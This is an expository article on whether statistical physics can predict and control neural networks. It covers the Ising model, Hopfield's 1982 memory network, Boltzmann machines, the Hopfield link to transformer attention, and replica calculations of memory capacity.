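# Can large learning systems be predicted and controlled from the rules of their simple parts? What statistical physics has offered AI

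## What is being predicted, and the physics behind the idea

In statistical physics, researchers calculate how a large system behaves from the rules its parts follow. A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules, too many to track, but physicists can calculate the pressure on the walls of the container from the mechanics of single collisions. Since 1982, when John Hopfield argued that memory is a collective property, physicists have tried the same approach on artificial neural networks, the learning systems behind current AI.

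The simplest form of the argument is that engineers know the rule each part of a network follows, and there are very many parts, so they should be able to calculate the behaviour of the whole. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, 2021) compares this to the history of thermodynamics, which began as a set of empirical rules about steam engines. Maxwell, Boltzmann and Gibbs later derived those rules from the motion of molecules. Networks are easier in one respect, because engineers put the neurons there themselves, whereas the existence of molecules was once disputed.

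*Statistical Mechanical Analysis of the Dynamics of Learning in Perceptrons* (1997) acknowledges that the method gives up on solving for the individual elements and uses their laws only to calculate laws for a few large-scale quantities. Here, a unit is one simple part, its local rule is the rule by which it responds to its inputs, and a collective quantity is any number that describes the whole system, such as pressure.

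### Networks, loss and language models

The basic unit of a neural network is an artificial neuron. It multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (Hohm, 2026) gives the example of a neuron with two inputs, each either 0 or 1. Both weights are 1, the bias is −1.5, and the neuron outputs 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. It therefore outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is the logical AND. A single neuron of this type can't compute "one or the other but not both", but several in sequence can. A layer is a set of neurons side by side, whose outputs become the inputs of the next layer. A deep network has many layers.

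Nobody writes the weights by hand. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples. The usual method is gradient descent:

new weights = old weights − η × (slope of the loss with respect to the weights)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Suppose there is one weight w and the loss is (w − 3)². Starting from w = 0 with η = 0.1, the slope is −6, so w moves to 0.6. There the slope is −4.8, so w moves to 1.08, and further steps bring it closer to 3. Training a large model does this for hundreds of billions of weights at once.

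A language model is a network that receives text, cut into words or word fragments called tokens, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If p is always one in ten, the loss is ln 10, or about 2.3. Researchers often report the perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, or 10 in this case. To write text, a program uses the model's probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

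Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that the "equations of motion" of deep learning are open to inspection, and that experimenters can record every weight and every slope. They see the obstacle as complexity, since billions of quantities all act on one another. They are optimistic about a theory but concede that engineers train networks by methods they found largely through trial and error.

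### Averages, particular behaviours and control

"The behaviour of the whole" can mean different things, and much confusion comes from mixing them up. It can mean an average over the system, such as the pressure of a gas or the loss of a language model on a large body of text. It can mean a particular, possibly rare, behaviour, such as whether a model will give a dangerous answer to a specific request. Or the question may be whether the available inputs can control the system, by bringing it to a chosen state or at least keeping its behaviour within chosen limits.

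A theory can predict a model's average loss accurately without predicting its rare behaviours. Suppose two language models agree on everything except one request in a million, where one of them goes badly wrong and its loss is higher by 10. Their average losses differ by only 0.00001, so a theory could predict the average loss to four decimal places and be equally accurate for both models. Conversely, someone who has found a request that reliably breaks a model can predict its reply to that request but may know nothing about its average loss.

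Control is separate from prediction. People can predict the time of high tide years ahead but can't change it, while a thermostat can hold a room at 20 degrees without predicting how the air will move. Control needs an input that acts on the right quantity, strongly and quickly enough, and a correct forecast doesn't supply one. A forecast also usually describes a system left to itself, so it may stop being true once someone intervenes.

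Statistical physics aims mainly to predict averages. Simon and colleagues expect their theory to do the same, describing coarse aggregate statistics and favouring accurate predictions of the average case over guarantees about the worst one. They place it farthest from what they call model psychology, meaning a model's capabilities, personality and goals, but they hope a mature theory will help with oversight and control by identifying the variables that matter. Even the step from local rules to averages is open to challenge. The physicist Philip Anderson objected in 1972 that knowing the laws of the parts does not let anyone reconstruct the whole.

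### Why large numbers help, and what stops them helping

If you toss 10,000 fair coins, the expected number of heads is 5,000, and the typical deviation from it is 50, or 1%. With a million coins, the typical deviation falls to 0.1% of the expected number. The total becomes proportionally more predictable as the number of coins grows, even though each coin is as unpredictable as before.

In general, if N independent units each have mean μ and standard deviation σ, their sum has variance Nσ², because the variances of independent quantities add. Their average has variance σ²/N, so its standard deviation is σ/√N, or (σ/μ)/√N relative to the mean. For a coin that scores 1 or 0, σ and μ are both one half, so the relative spread is 1/√N. For 10²² molecules, the same formula gives one part in 10¹¹, which is why a pressure gauge gives a steady reading.

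This result requires the units to be independent. If every pair of units has a correlation of just 0.01, far too small to notice in any one pair, the variance of the average becomes σ²(1/N + 0.01 × (1 − 1/N)). For N = 10,000, the relative fluctuation is then about 10% instead of 1%, roughly what a hundred independent units would give. Adding more units can't bring it below 10%, because the second term doesn't shrink.

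The rule also fails when a few units dominate. If one coin counts for a tenth of the total, the total fluctuates by at least 10% however many other coins there are. A few neurons can dominate real language models in this way. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched 21 models for the smallest set of neurons whose removal would wreck the model. In one with 72 billion weights and, by their count, over 1.1 billion neurons, removing three was enough. When they asked a 70-billion-weight model "What is the capital of France?", it gave "Paris" a probability of 0.74 with one critical neuron switched off, 0.46 with two off, and 0.000005 with all three off.

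They searched for the worst case, which is a very different test from picking three neurons at random from a billion. The number needed also varied, and one 32-billion-weight model took 28. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) tests single weights. Setting a few known critical weights to zero raised the perplexity of one 7-billion-weight model about 4,400-fold, and four other models collapsed similarly. But in five further models, zeroing weights chosen purely by size had no measurable effect. So dominant parts exist, but choosing weights by size doesn't reliably find them. The choice of collective quantity matters too, since the 7-billion-weight model still answered 60.5% of a set of four-choice science questions correctly after the change, down from 73.3%.

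### The Ising model

The coins do not influence one another. The standard model of units that do is the Ising model, which physicists introduced in the 1920s to describe magnets. Its units are "spins" on a lattice, each pointing up (+1) or down (−1). A pair of neighbours has energy −J if they agree and +J if they disagree, where J is the strength of the coupling. Agreement lowers the energy, but heat makes agreement less likely. At temperature T, the probability of any arrangement with energy E is proportional to e^(−E/T), with T in suitable units. Nearly all arrangements are therefore about equally likely in a hot magnet, while a cold one stays close to the arrangements of lowest energy.

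The collective quantity of interest is the magnetization m, the average of all the spins. It is 1 if all the spins point up and 0 if half point each way.

To calculate m exactly one would have to sum over 2^N arrangements. Mean-field theory takes a shortcut, in which each unit responds to the average of the others. Pick one spin. Its neighbours push on it with a total force h, so it has energy −h when it points up and +h when it points down. Its two probabilities are then proportional to e^(h/T) and e^(−h/T), and its average value is

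(e^(h/T) − e^(−h/T)) / (e^(h/T) + e^(−h/T)) = tanh(h/T)

If the spin has z neighbours, h is J times the sum of their z values. Now replace each neighbour by the average m, which gives h = zJm. Choose units in which zJ = 1, and h is simply m. Since the chosen spin is no different from the rest, its average must itself equal m. That gives one equation for the whole magnet:

m = tanh(m/T)

One way to solve the equation is to guess a value of m, put it into the right-hand side and repeat with the result. At T = 1.2, starting from full alignment, the values run 1, 0.68, 0.51, 0.40, 0.32 and so on toward zero. The only solution is m = 0, so the magnet has no overall direction. At T = 0.8, the values run 1, 0.85, 0.79, 0.75, 0.74 and settle at m ≈ 0.71. By symmetry, −0.71 is also a solution. Zero still solves the equation, but it is unstable because the right-hand side is close to m/T for small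 m, so at T = 0.8 each round multiplies a slight imbalance by about 1.25. The behavior changes at T = 1, where that multiplier equals 1.

This is a phase transition, a change in collective behaviour at a critical value of some setting, here the temperature. The magnetization is its order parameter, the collective quantity that is zero in one phase and non-zero in the other. Each spin follows the same local rule above and below T = 1. The transition is strictly sharp only in an infinite magnet, because for any finite N the exact sum over arrangements varies smoothly with temperature. But as Hohm remarks, a bucket of water contains some 10²⁵ molecules, and it freezes abruptly enough for all practical purposes.

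For the magnet at T = 0.8, the theory predicts the size of the magnetization, 0.71, but not whether it will point up or down, which depends on small accidents as the magnet cools. It also predicts that about 14% of the spins point against the majority, but not which ones. Adding an outside field to the equation shows what it takes to control the magnet. A weak opposing field fails to reverse it, because the original magnetized state remains a solution until the field exceeds about 0.06 in the same units.

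The mean-field equation becomes exact as N grows if every spin interacts equally with every other. This version is called the Curie–Weiss model, and Hohm derives the equation for it by counting arrangements. Mean-field theory is less accurate on real lattices. For a chain of spins, it predicts a transition at T = 2J, but the exact solution has no transition. On a square grid, it predicts a transition at 4J, while the exact value is about 2.27J. The errors come from correlations between neighbours, which the averaging ignores and which extend farther as the magnet approaches its critical temperature. At the critical temperature, the 1/√N rule fails even in the Curie–Weiss model, where this temperature is T = 1 and the fluctuation of m shrinks only as 1/N^(1/4). With 10,000 spins the fluctuation is about 0.11, on a scale where full alignment is 1, and reducing it to 0.01 takes more than 100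 million spins.

The model is useful despite such errors because systems with different parts can share the same large-scale behaviour, a finding called universality. Just below a magnet's critical temperature, its magnetization grows as a power of the distance from that temperature. Mean-field theory predicts a power of 1/2, but the true value for three-dimensional Ising magnets is about 0.33. The difference in density between a liquid and its vapour vanishes with the same power near the liquid's critical point, although a fluid has no spins. Physicists believe that such powers depend on a few general features, such as the number of dimensions and the range of the interaction. Experiments support this, though nobody has proved it in general.

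The explanation comes from a procedure called the renormalization group. One sums over half the spins, which leaves a coarser magnet with altered couplings, and then repeats the step. In Hohm's rough calculation for the square grid, one kind of deviation from the critical couplings grows by a factor of 1.72 at each step, while another shrinks by a factor of 0.39. After ten steps, the first is over 200 times larger and the second has almost disappeared. Most microscopic details shrink in the same way as the second. If something similar held for neural networks, a theory could ignore most of the differences between designs. Simon and colleagues report encouraging signs, such as image generators of different designs that turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how far such agreement extends.

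### Couplings that come from data

Training sets the couplings in a neural network, whereas the material fixes them in a piece of iron, and this leaves two ways of matching a network to a magnet. Pei (2025), in *Statistical physics for artificial neural networks*, matches neurons to spins and weights to the couplings between them. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, match the weights themselves to the spins, and the loss to the energy. The second matching suits the study of training, which changes the weights. Huang and Deng caution that the loss isn't strictly a physical energy, since it depends on the data and can change with the way the network is trained. Pei finds no network counterpart to the order parameter, so anyone who claims a phase transition in a network has to say first which collective quantity is supposed to change.

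Training also undermines the simplest argument for predictability. Before training, the weights are independent random draws, so the 1/√N rule applies to sums over them much as it does to coin flips. Gradient descent then adjusts all the weights to fit the same examples, so they are no longer independent. Roberts and Yaida acknowledge that a trained network depends on the fine tuning of its components, and that this tuning obscures any large-scale account of why the network computes one function rather than another.

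The examples also have their own structure. In ordinary text, a few words are extremely common and a great many are rare, with frequencies that roughly follow a power law, and sentences are built from phrases, which are built from words. Sceptics say the field needs a theory of data rather than a theory of networks. Simon and colleagues answer that it needs both, and they list a theory of natural data among their open problems. Until there is one, experimenters have to check case by case whether a calculation that assumes random, structureless data also holds for text.

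## Hopfield's argument of 1982 that memory is a collective property

In 1982 John Hopfield, a physicist then at the California Institute of Technology and Bell Laboratories, avoided the complications of training by setting his network's weights with a formula. He showed that a network with those weights would act as a memory.

Most of the pieces of Hopfield's model already existed. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described neurons as on–off threshold units in 1943, and in 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that the connection between two neurons strengthens when they are active together. In 1972 Shun-ichi Amari analysed memory in networks whose outputs feed back as inputs, and in 1974 William Little studied persistent states in a network of on–off neurons. Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, therefore warns against crediting Hopfield with inventing associative memory.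 In Dehghani's account, Hopfield's advance was to combine these pieces with an energy function, which let him prove, without following each neuron, that the whole network settles.

### The units and their local rule

Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, began by observing that sound waves need collisions between atoms, but almost any reasonable force between the atoms will produce them. He wondered whether some kinds of computation might likewise arise in large groups of neurons, whatever the details. He chose to study content-addressable memory, where part of an item is enough to retrieve the rest. His example was the journal reference for a 1941 paper on the Ising model by Kramers and Wannier. The fragment "& Wannier, (1941)" should retrieve the full reference, and a good memory should manage it even if the name is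 misspelled "Vannier".

Each of the N units is either on or off. Hopfield mostly wrote these states as 1 and 0, but the algebra is simpler with +1 and −1, as for the spins of a magnet. Let sᵢ be the state of unit i, and Jᵢⱼ the weight of the connection from unit j to unit i. The local rule is to pick one unit at random, add up its inputs,

hᵢ = Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sⱼ

and set the unit to +1 if hᵢ is positive and to −1 if hᵢ is negative. If hᵢ is zero, the unit stays as it is. Then the rule picks another unit, whose inputs include any change just made. There is no common clock, because Hopfield saw no evidence of one in the brain.

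To store a set of patterns, where ξᵢ is the state of unit i in a pattern, he set the weights to

Jᵢⱼ = Σ ξᵢ ξⱼ (summed over the patterns), with Jᵢᵢ = 0

Each pattern adds 1 to the weight between two units if they agree in it and subtracts 1 if they disagree, which is a version of Hebb's proposal. Every weight is a sum over all the patterns, so no single weight contains a readable copy of any of them.

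### Why the network has to settle

The energy function assigns a number to each state of the network:

E = −½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

This is the energy of an Ising magnet in which every pair of spins has its own coupling. The factor ½ is there because the double sum counts each pair twice.

Suppose unit i changes from s to s′ while all the others stay the same. Terms that don't involve unit i don't change. Unit i appears in the sum once with the weights coming into it (Jᵢⱼ) and once with the weights going out of it (Jⱼᵢ), so the energy changes by

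ΔE = −½ (s′ − s) Σⱼ (Jᵢⱼ + Jⱼᵢ) sⱼ

Now assume that the weights are symmetric, meaning Jᵢⱼ = Jⱼᵢ. The sum is then just 2hᵢ, which gives

ΔE = −(s′ − s) hᵢ

If hᵢ is positive, the rule can only change the unit from −1 to +1, so s′ − s = 2 and the energy falls by 2hᵢ. If hᵢ is negative, the rule can only change the unit from +1 to −1, and the energy falls by 2|hᵢ|. Since every flip lowers the energy, the network can never return to a state it has left. There are only 2^N states, so the network must eventually reach one in which the rule changes no unit.

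Without symmetry, a unit still responds only to its incoming weights, but the energy also depends on its outgoing ones, so an update can raise the energy. If two units have J₁₂ = +1 and J₂₁ = −1, unit 1 takes the same state as unit 2, and unit 2 takes the opposite state to unit 1. Starting from (+1, +1), they cycle endlessly through (+1, −1), (−1, −1), (−1, +1) and (+1, +1). Updating one unit at a time also matters, because two units with a symmetric weight of −1 that both start at +1 and update simultaneously will keep flipping together between +1 and −1.

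A network of four units that stores the single pattern (+1, +1, −1, −1) illustrates the proof. Its weights J₁₂ and J₃₄ are +1, and the other four are −1. In the stored pattern, each of the six pairs contributes −1, so the energy is −6. Flipping the first unit changes the contribution of each of its three pairs to +1, which raises the energy to 0. The input to the first unit is h₁ = 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so the rule flips it back and the energy falls by 2 × 3, to −6. Applying the rule to any of the other units first changes nothing, because their inputs (1, −1 and −1) have the same signs as their states.

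With two units wrong, the energy is 2 and the outcome depends on chance. If a wrong unit updates first, the network recovers the pattern. If a correct unit updates first, it flips, and the network ends in the mirror image (−1, −1, +1, +1), which also has energy −6. The proof guarantees that the network stops, but it doesn't determine which state the network stops in.

### How many memories fit

A network that stores only one pattern is mathematically equivalent to a magnet. If each unit counts as "up" when it agrees with the pattern, every coupling favours agreement between units. The average of ξᵢsᵢ, called the overlap, then takes the place of the magnetization. Dehghani shows that when noise is added to the units, the overlap m obeys the magnet's mean-field equation, m = tanh(m/T), as long as the number of patterns stays small compared with N. The overlap is thus an order parameter that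 measures whether the network recalls a pattern.

When a network stores many patterns, each unit also receives interference from the patterns not being recalled. In Hopfield's version with 1s and 0s, where N units store n patterns, the recalled pattern gives each unit a correct input of average size N/2, while the other n − 1 patterns add a random input of typical size √((n − 1)N/2). For 100 units and 10 patterns, the correct input is 50 and the random input is about 21. Hopfield calculated that the interference would flip any one unit with probability 0.0091, so all 100 units should be right about 40% of the time. In his simulation, they were all right 60% of the time.

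Hopfield simulated networks of 30 and 100 units, starting each at a stored pattern. When a 100-unit network stored 5 patterns, it almost always stayed at the pattern where it started. When it stored 15, about half the runs ended with fewer than five wrong units, and the rest ended in quite different states. He concluded that a network of N units can hold about 0.15N patterns before errors become severe. A much harder calculation later gave the exact limit for large networks, 0.138N. Representing the units' states as +1 and −1 instead of 0 and 1 halves the variance of the interference relative to the signal, which doubles the number of patterns the network can store at a given accuracy.

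To test recall from a damaged cue, Hopfield used 30 units and 5 stored patterns. The network reached the nearest memory more than 90% of the time when the starting state differed from it in up to five units, and 20% of the time when it differed in 12. From random starting states, about 85% of runs ended in one of the memories or their mirror images, and about 10% ended in other stable states that matched nothing he had stored. The weight formula normally produces such unwanted states. For example, Dehghani notes that a majority vote among three stored patterns can be stable, at an energy about three quarters as deep as that of a real memory.

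Adding patterns beyond the limit makes all the memories irretrievable. Hopfield prevented this by keeping each weight between −3 and 3. New patterns then gradually overwrite old ones, and the network keeps the most recent.

### How far the result is robust

Hopfield claimed that these collective properties depend only weakly on the details of the model. This mattered for biology because real connections between neurons generally aren't symmetric. He tested the claim by altering the weights. When he kept only the sign of each weight, a network of 100 units made about as many errors with 9 patterns as it had made with 12 before. When he made every connection run in one direction only, errors rose but the network still had stable states, and he calculated that the ratio of signal to interference fell by a factor of √2.

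He also tried entirely random, asymmetric weights, for which the proof fails. Networks of 30 units mostly settled anyway, and 50 runs with the same weights would all end in one of two or three states. Occasionally a network cycled between states or wandered within a small region. Hopfield explained this by splitting each change in energy into a part that is always negative and a part that, for random weights, averages to zero. The second part acts like heat, which disturbs the descent but usually doesn't stop it.

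Hopfield varied the weights in his tests much more than he varied the kind of memories stored. Nearly all of his patterns were random, because he reasoned that a nervous system that codes information efficiently would produce random-looking patterns. Two random patterns of 100 units differ in about 50 places. When he stored a pair that differed in only 20, the corresponding stable states shifted, and at 10 they often merged. English sentences, or photographs of faces, resemble one another far more than random patterns do, so the robustness he found may not extend to them.

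### Adding noise and a rule for learning

A network that always moves downhill in energy gets stuck in the first valley it reaches. That suits a memory, where the nearest valley is the right answer. It doesn't suit a task such as interpreting an ambiguous drawing, where the network should find the best interpretation overall. Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985), in *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines*, therefore made the units noisy. If turning a unit on would lower the energy by ΔE, the unit comes on with probability

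p = 1 / (1 + e^(−ΔE/T))

At T = 1, a unit with ΔE = 2 comes on 88% of the time and one with ΔE = −2 comes on 12% of the time, so the network can occasionally climb out of an energy valley. It eventually reaches thermal equilibrium. The units keep changing, but the probability of each overall state settles at a value proportional to e^(−E/T), as in a magnet.

This gives a simple way to learn the weights from examples. Set T = 1 and write Z for the sum of e^(−E) over all states, so that ln P = −E − ln Z for any one state. With units that are 1 or 0, raising the weight wᵢⱼ slightly lowers E in proportion to sᵢsⱼ, and raises ln Z in proportion to the average of sᵢsⱼ over the freely running network. To make the examples more probable, then, one changes each weight by

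Δwᵢⱼ = ε (pᵢⱼ − p′ᵢⱼ)

Here pᵢⱼ is the fraction of the time that both units are on while the examples hold the input units fixed, p′ᵢⱼ is the same fraction when the network runs freely, and ε is a small step size. If all the weights start at zero, two units in the freely running network are both on a quarter of the time. If they are both on in 60% of the examples, the weight between them rises by 0.35ε.

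The rule adjusts each weight using only the behaviour of the two units it connects, yet it improves a measure of the whole network's fit to the data. It also works for hidden units, which don't represent the input directly. These matter because some regularities don't show up in pairs of units. For example, if either none or two of three units are on, and the four possible states are equally common, any two of the units look like independent coin flips. A network of these three units can learn the pattern only if a hidden unit is added.

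Ackley and colleagues admitted that their algorithm was very slow. Before each change to the weights, the network must reach equilibrium twice, once with the examples in place and once without them. Hinton (2024) explained in his Nobel lecture, *Boltzmann Machines*, that reaching equilibrium takes longer as learning makes the weights larger. Backpropagation, which Hinton was developing with David Rumelhart at about the same time, does not require equilibrium. Signals pass forward through the layers, and the chain rule of calculus then gives the slope of the loss for every weight in a single backward pass.

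The physics models still contributed to backpropagation's success. Backpropagation needs units with graded outputs, since an on–off step has no useful slope, and Physics Today's *Nobel Prize highlights neural networks’ physics roots* (2024) points out that Hopfield had introduced a network of such units in 1984. This network still had an energy function, provided the weights were symmetric and each unit's output rose with its input. Early networks with five or more layers were also hard to train by backpropagation. In the 2000s Hinton addressed this with restricted Boltzmann machines, which have no connections between hidden units, so all the hidden units can update at once. He trained them one layer at a time to find good starting weights, then finished the training with backpropagation. Google put a speech recogniser based on this method into production in 2012. Researchers soon found faster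 ways to choose starting weights, and Hinton compares the machines to an enzyme that is no longer needed after helping a reaction happen.

The switch to backpropagation also gave up Hopfield's guarantee. In a network whose signals run only forward, the weights aren't symmetric and the states have no energy function. Training lowers the loss on the training examples if the steps are small enough. The loss measures the network's average performance on those examples, whereas Hopfield's proof covered every run from every starting state.

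### Denser memories and the match with attention

The limit of about 0.15N patterns comes from the shape of the energy function. The match of a pattern is Σᵢ ξᵢsᵢ, which equals N when the network is in exactly that pattern. Hopfield's energy is −½ times the sum of the squared matches, plus a constant. In *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition* (2016), Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield replaced the square with a faster-growing function, such as a higher power.

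In a network of 100 units, the pattern being recalled has a match of 100, while an unrelated random pattern has a match of about plus or minus 10. Squaring these matches gives 10,000 and 100, while raising them to the fourth power gives 100 million and 10,000, so it takes far more unrelated patterns to outweigh the right one. Dehghani shows that when matches are raised to the n-th power, a network of N units can hold a number of patterns that grows as N^(n−1) at a fixed error rate per unit. If every unit must be right, his formula gives roughly 11 patterns for 100 units with squares, 360 with cubes and 7,200 with fourth powers. His simulations suggest that the formula's estimates are somewhat low for networks of this size.

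The drawback of the extra capacity is that a cubic energy couples units three at a time, which no ordinary connection does. Krotov and Hopfield later restored pairwise connections by adding a second group of units to represent the memories, but the number of weights then grows with the number of memories. Dehghani makes the same point about networks with an exponential function in place of the power. They can have exponentially many stable states, but this doesn't mean that a fixed number of weights can store an exponentially large set of arbitrary data.

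The exponential version leads to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. At the core of a transformer is a step called attention. For each token, the network computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with another list, the key, for each token it can draw on. It then takes a weighted average of a third set of lists, the values, giving more weight to tokens whose keys match the query. Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues showed in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020) that this is the same calculation as one update of a Hopfield network with continuous states. In the memory version, the new state is a weighted average of the stored patterns, where each pattern has weight

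e^(β × match) / (sum of e^(β × match) over all patterns)

and β sets how selective the average is. If three patterns have matches of 4, 2 and 0, then β = 1 gives them weights of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so the best match dominates. With β = 0.25, the weights are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, and the result is a blend. Attention uses the same formula, with β equal to 1 over the square root of the length of a key.

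Hopfield's proof does not cover transformers. Dehghani points out that the match is exact only if the keys and values are both the stored patterns, whereas a transformer normally learns separate keys and values. The proof also concerns where a network settles when it repeats one update, so it has little bearing on a transformer, which performs each update once as signals pass through a fixed stack of different layers, with other operations in between.

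The match has nevertheless revived interest in memory models. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* used it to design new network layers. *Phase Kernel Lifts Capacity of Dense Associative Memory* (2026) cites work that relates one-layer transformers to memory retrieval, and work that treats diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, as associative memories. Other work, such as *Free energy landscape of Dense Associative Memory* (2026), studies the physics of the memory models themselves. These models are much simpler than a full language model, and the limits that Dehghani lists still separate the two.

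### A rule chosen to make the proof work

Physicists normally start with the interactions in a material and work out which states they favour. Haim Sompolinsky, one of the physicists who took up the model in the 1980s, told Physics Today that Hopfield did the opposite in the 1982 paper, starting with the states he wanted and looking for interactions that would favour them. Hopfield chose symmetric weights and one-at-a-time updates, which let him prove that the network settles. Because he designed the network to produce the states he wanted, his success is limited evidence for prediction in general. It shows that simple parts can produce a useful collective behaviour that their designer can predict, but not that someone handed a large network with unknown weights could predict its behaviour.

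The runs with random asymmetric weights count somewhat against this objection, because those networks mostly settled even though no proof guaranteed that they would. But they had only 30 units, and Dehghani notes that asymmetric networks in general can cycle or behave chaotically. Hopfield also tried adding asymmetric weights to make the network step from one memory to the next in a chosen order, but he couldn't get sequences longer than four states, and the network didn't follow even those faithfully. He had no energy function for this behaviour and very little control over it, though he had good control over which memories the network stored.

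Hopfield and Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that made machine learning with neural networks possible. CGTN's *Nobel-winning physicist 'unnerved' by AI technology he helped create* (2024) reported that, on the day of the announcement, Hopfield called the lack of understanding of modern AI "very, very unnerving". He worried that a system's collective properties may change once all its interactions are present, so that "some spontaneous but unwanted thing is lying hidden in the works". He compared this to ice-nine, the fictional crystal that freezes the world's oceans in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*. In an interview for the Nobel Prize's *John J. Hopfield* (2024), he said that if you don't understand why a system is powerful, you don't understand how to control it. He also said he would like to know how the microscopic physics gives rise to the larger system's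 properties.

The thermostat is a counterexample, but the remark does fit Hopfield's own network, where the formula that explains the memories is also used to set them. The unwanted stable states in his 1982 simulations were a small, harmless case of what he feared, and he could recognise them because he had a list of the memories he had stored. The Princeton physicist William Bialek raised the difficulty for modern networks in comments to Physics Today, asking what the order parameter is if something has emerged. Hopfield could answer that for his network because he had chosen the patterns to measure it against.

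## Calculating what networks can store and learn, from 1985

Hopfield based his limit of about 0.15N patterns on a rough estimate and small simulations. In 1985 Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky calculated the limit for very large networks, using a method physicists had developed for spin glasses. A spin glass is a magnet with random couplings, some favouring agreement between a pair of spins and others favouring disagreement. These couplings conflict. For example, if spin 1 should agree with spin 2, and spin 2 with spin 3, but spin 1 should disagree with spin 3, no arrangement satisfies all three. A large spin glass therefore has very many locally stable states, whereas an ordinary magnet has two.

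Hopfield's network becomes more like a spin glass as it stores more patterns. With one pattern it is equivalent to an ordinary magnet, but with many random patterns, no arrangement of the units satisfies all the weights.

### The replica method

Physicists calculate averages, such as the average energy, from the slopes of ln Z, where Z is the partition function, the sum of e^(−E/T) over all states. In Hopfield's network, E depends on the stored patterns, which are drawn at random, so Z varies from draw to draw. To find the typical case, which holds for almost all draws, physicists average ln Z over the draws. Averaging Z itself would give the wrong answer, because a few rare draws can dominate the average. Suppose Z is e^10 in 99 draws out of 100 and e^50 in the other one. The average of ln Z is 10.4, close to the typical value of 10, but the logarithm of the average Z is 45.4.

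Unfortunately, ln Z is hard to average over random patterns. Whole-number powers of Z are much easier, and the replica method exploits this through the identity

average of ln Z = limit, as n goes to 0, of (1/n) × ln(average of Zⁿ)

In the example, n = 0.001 already gives 10.41. The calculation then goes as follows.

1. Take n to be a whole number. Zⁿ is then the partition function of n copies, or replicas, of the network, all with the same stored patterns.
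2. Average over the patterns. For any one set of patterns the copies don't influence each other, but averaging couples them, because they all respond to the same random weights. The individual units drop out, leaving a formula in a few order parameters. The main ones are the overlap m of each copy with the pattern it is recalling, and the overlap q between each pair of copies.
3. Let N become very large. One set of values for the overlaps then outweighs all the others, so only that set matters.
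4. Assume that every pair of copies has the same overlap, which is called replica symmetry. The formula then makes sense for any n, and n can go to 0.

The result is a small set of self-consistent equations for the order parameters, much like the magnet's m = tanh(m/T).

Several of these steps are not rigorous. A formula that is correct at every whole number need not be correct near zero. For example, adding sin(πn) changes nothing at whole numbers but changes the slope at n = 0, which the method depends on. The calculation also lets N go to infinity before n goes to 0, but the identity requires the opposite order. *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, by Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, avoided the replica method because nobody had found a rigorous justification for swapping these limits.

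Replica symmetry can also be false. In a cold spin glass, assuming it leads to a negative entropy, which is impossible for a system with a countable set of states. Giorgio Parisi found a way to do without the assumption in 1979, and Michel Talagrand proved Parisi's solution correct for the standard spin-glass model in 2006. Replica symmetry also fails in Hopfield's network when there is little noise, but Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues report in *Neural networks* (2023) that correcting for this changes the estimates only slightly.

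### Why recall collapses at 0.138N

Let α be the load, meaning the number of stored patterns divided by N. Hopfield had estimated the interference from the patterns not being recalled as if every unit were already in its correct state. But wrong units increase the interference, and more interference makes more units wrong. The replica equations include this feedback. Without noise, they reduce to

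√(2α) = erf(y)/y − (2/√π) e^(−y²)

The overlap is m = erf(y), where y is the ratio of the input from the recalled pattern to √2 times the typical interference. The function erf(y) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity lies within √2 × y standard deviations of its mean.

The right-hand side of this equation never exceeds 0.525, a value it reaches at y ≈ 1.51. A solution with nonzero m therefore exists only if √(2α) is at most 0.525, so α can be at most 0.138. In a network of 1,000 units that stores 100 patterns, the equation gives about one wrong unit in the recalled pattern. With 138 patterns it gives about 16, so recall is still over 98% accurate. With a few more patterns, the only solution is m = 0, and the network loses the memory altogether. The equation predicts how many units will be wrong but doesn't identify them.

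Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky also worked out what happens when the units are noisy, and drew a phase diagram with the load on one axis and the noise level, or temperature T, on the other. At low load and low temperature, the memories are the deepest states of the network. Without noise, this holds up to a load of about 0.05. Between 0.05 and 0.138 the memories are still stable, so a network that starts near one stays there, but states that match no single memory are deeper. Above 0.138 the network is a spin glass and freezes into states that are useless as memories. At high temperature the units flip almost at random, and the network neither recalls nor freezes. When the load is very low, recall disappears at T = 1, as magnetization does in the mean-field magnet.

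Rigorous results for this model are weaker than those from the replica calculation. Charles Newman proved in 1988 that energy barriers surround the stored patterns up to a load of at least 0.056.

### How much the best weights can store

Hopfield's formula is only one way to set the weights. In 1988 Elizabeth Gardner, partly with Bernard Derrida, calculated how many patterns a network could store with the best possible weights. She held the patterns fixed and treated the weights as the variables. *Statistical mechanics of complex neural systems and high dimensional data* (2013) describes this as a key conceptual advance.

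A stored pattern is stable if the input to each unit has the same sign as the unit's state. For each unit, this condition depends only on its incoming weights. If the weights don't have to be symmetric, each unit can therefore be treated separately as a perceptron, a single neuron with N weights that has to give the right output, +1 or −1, for each of P input patterns.

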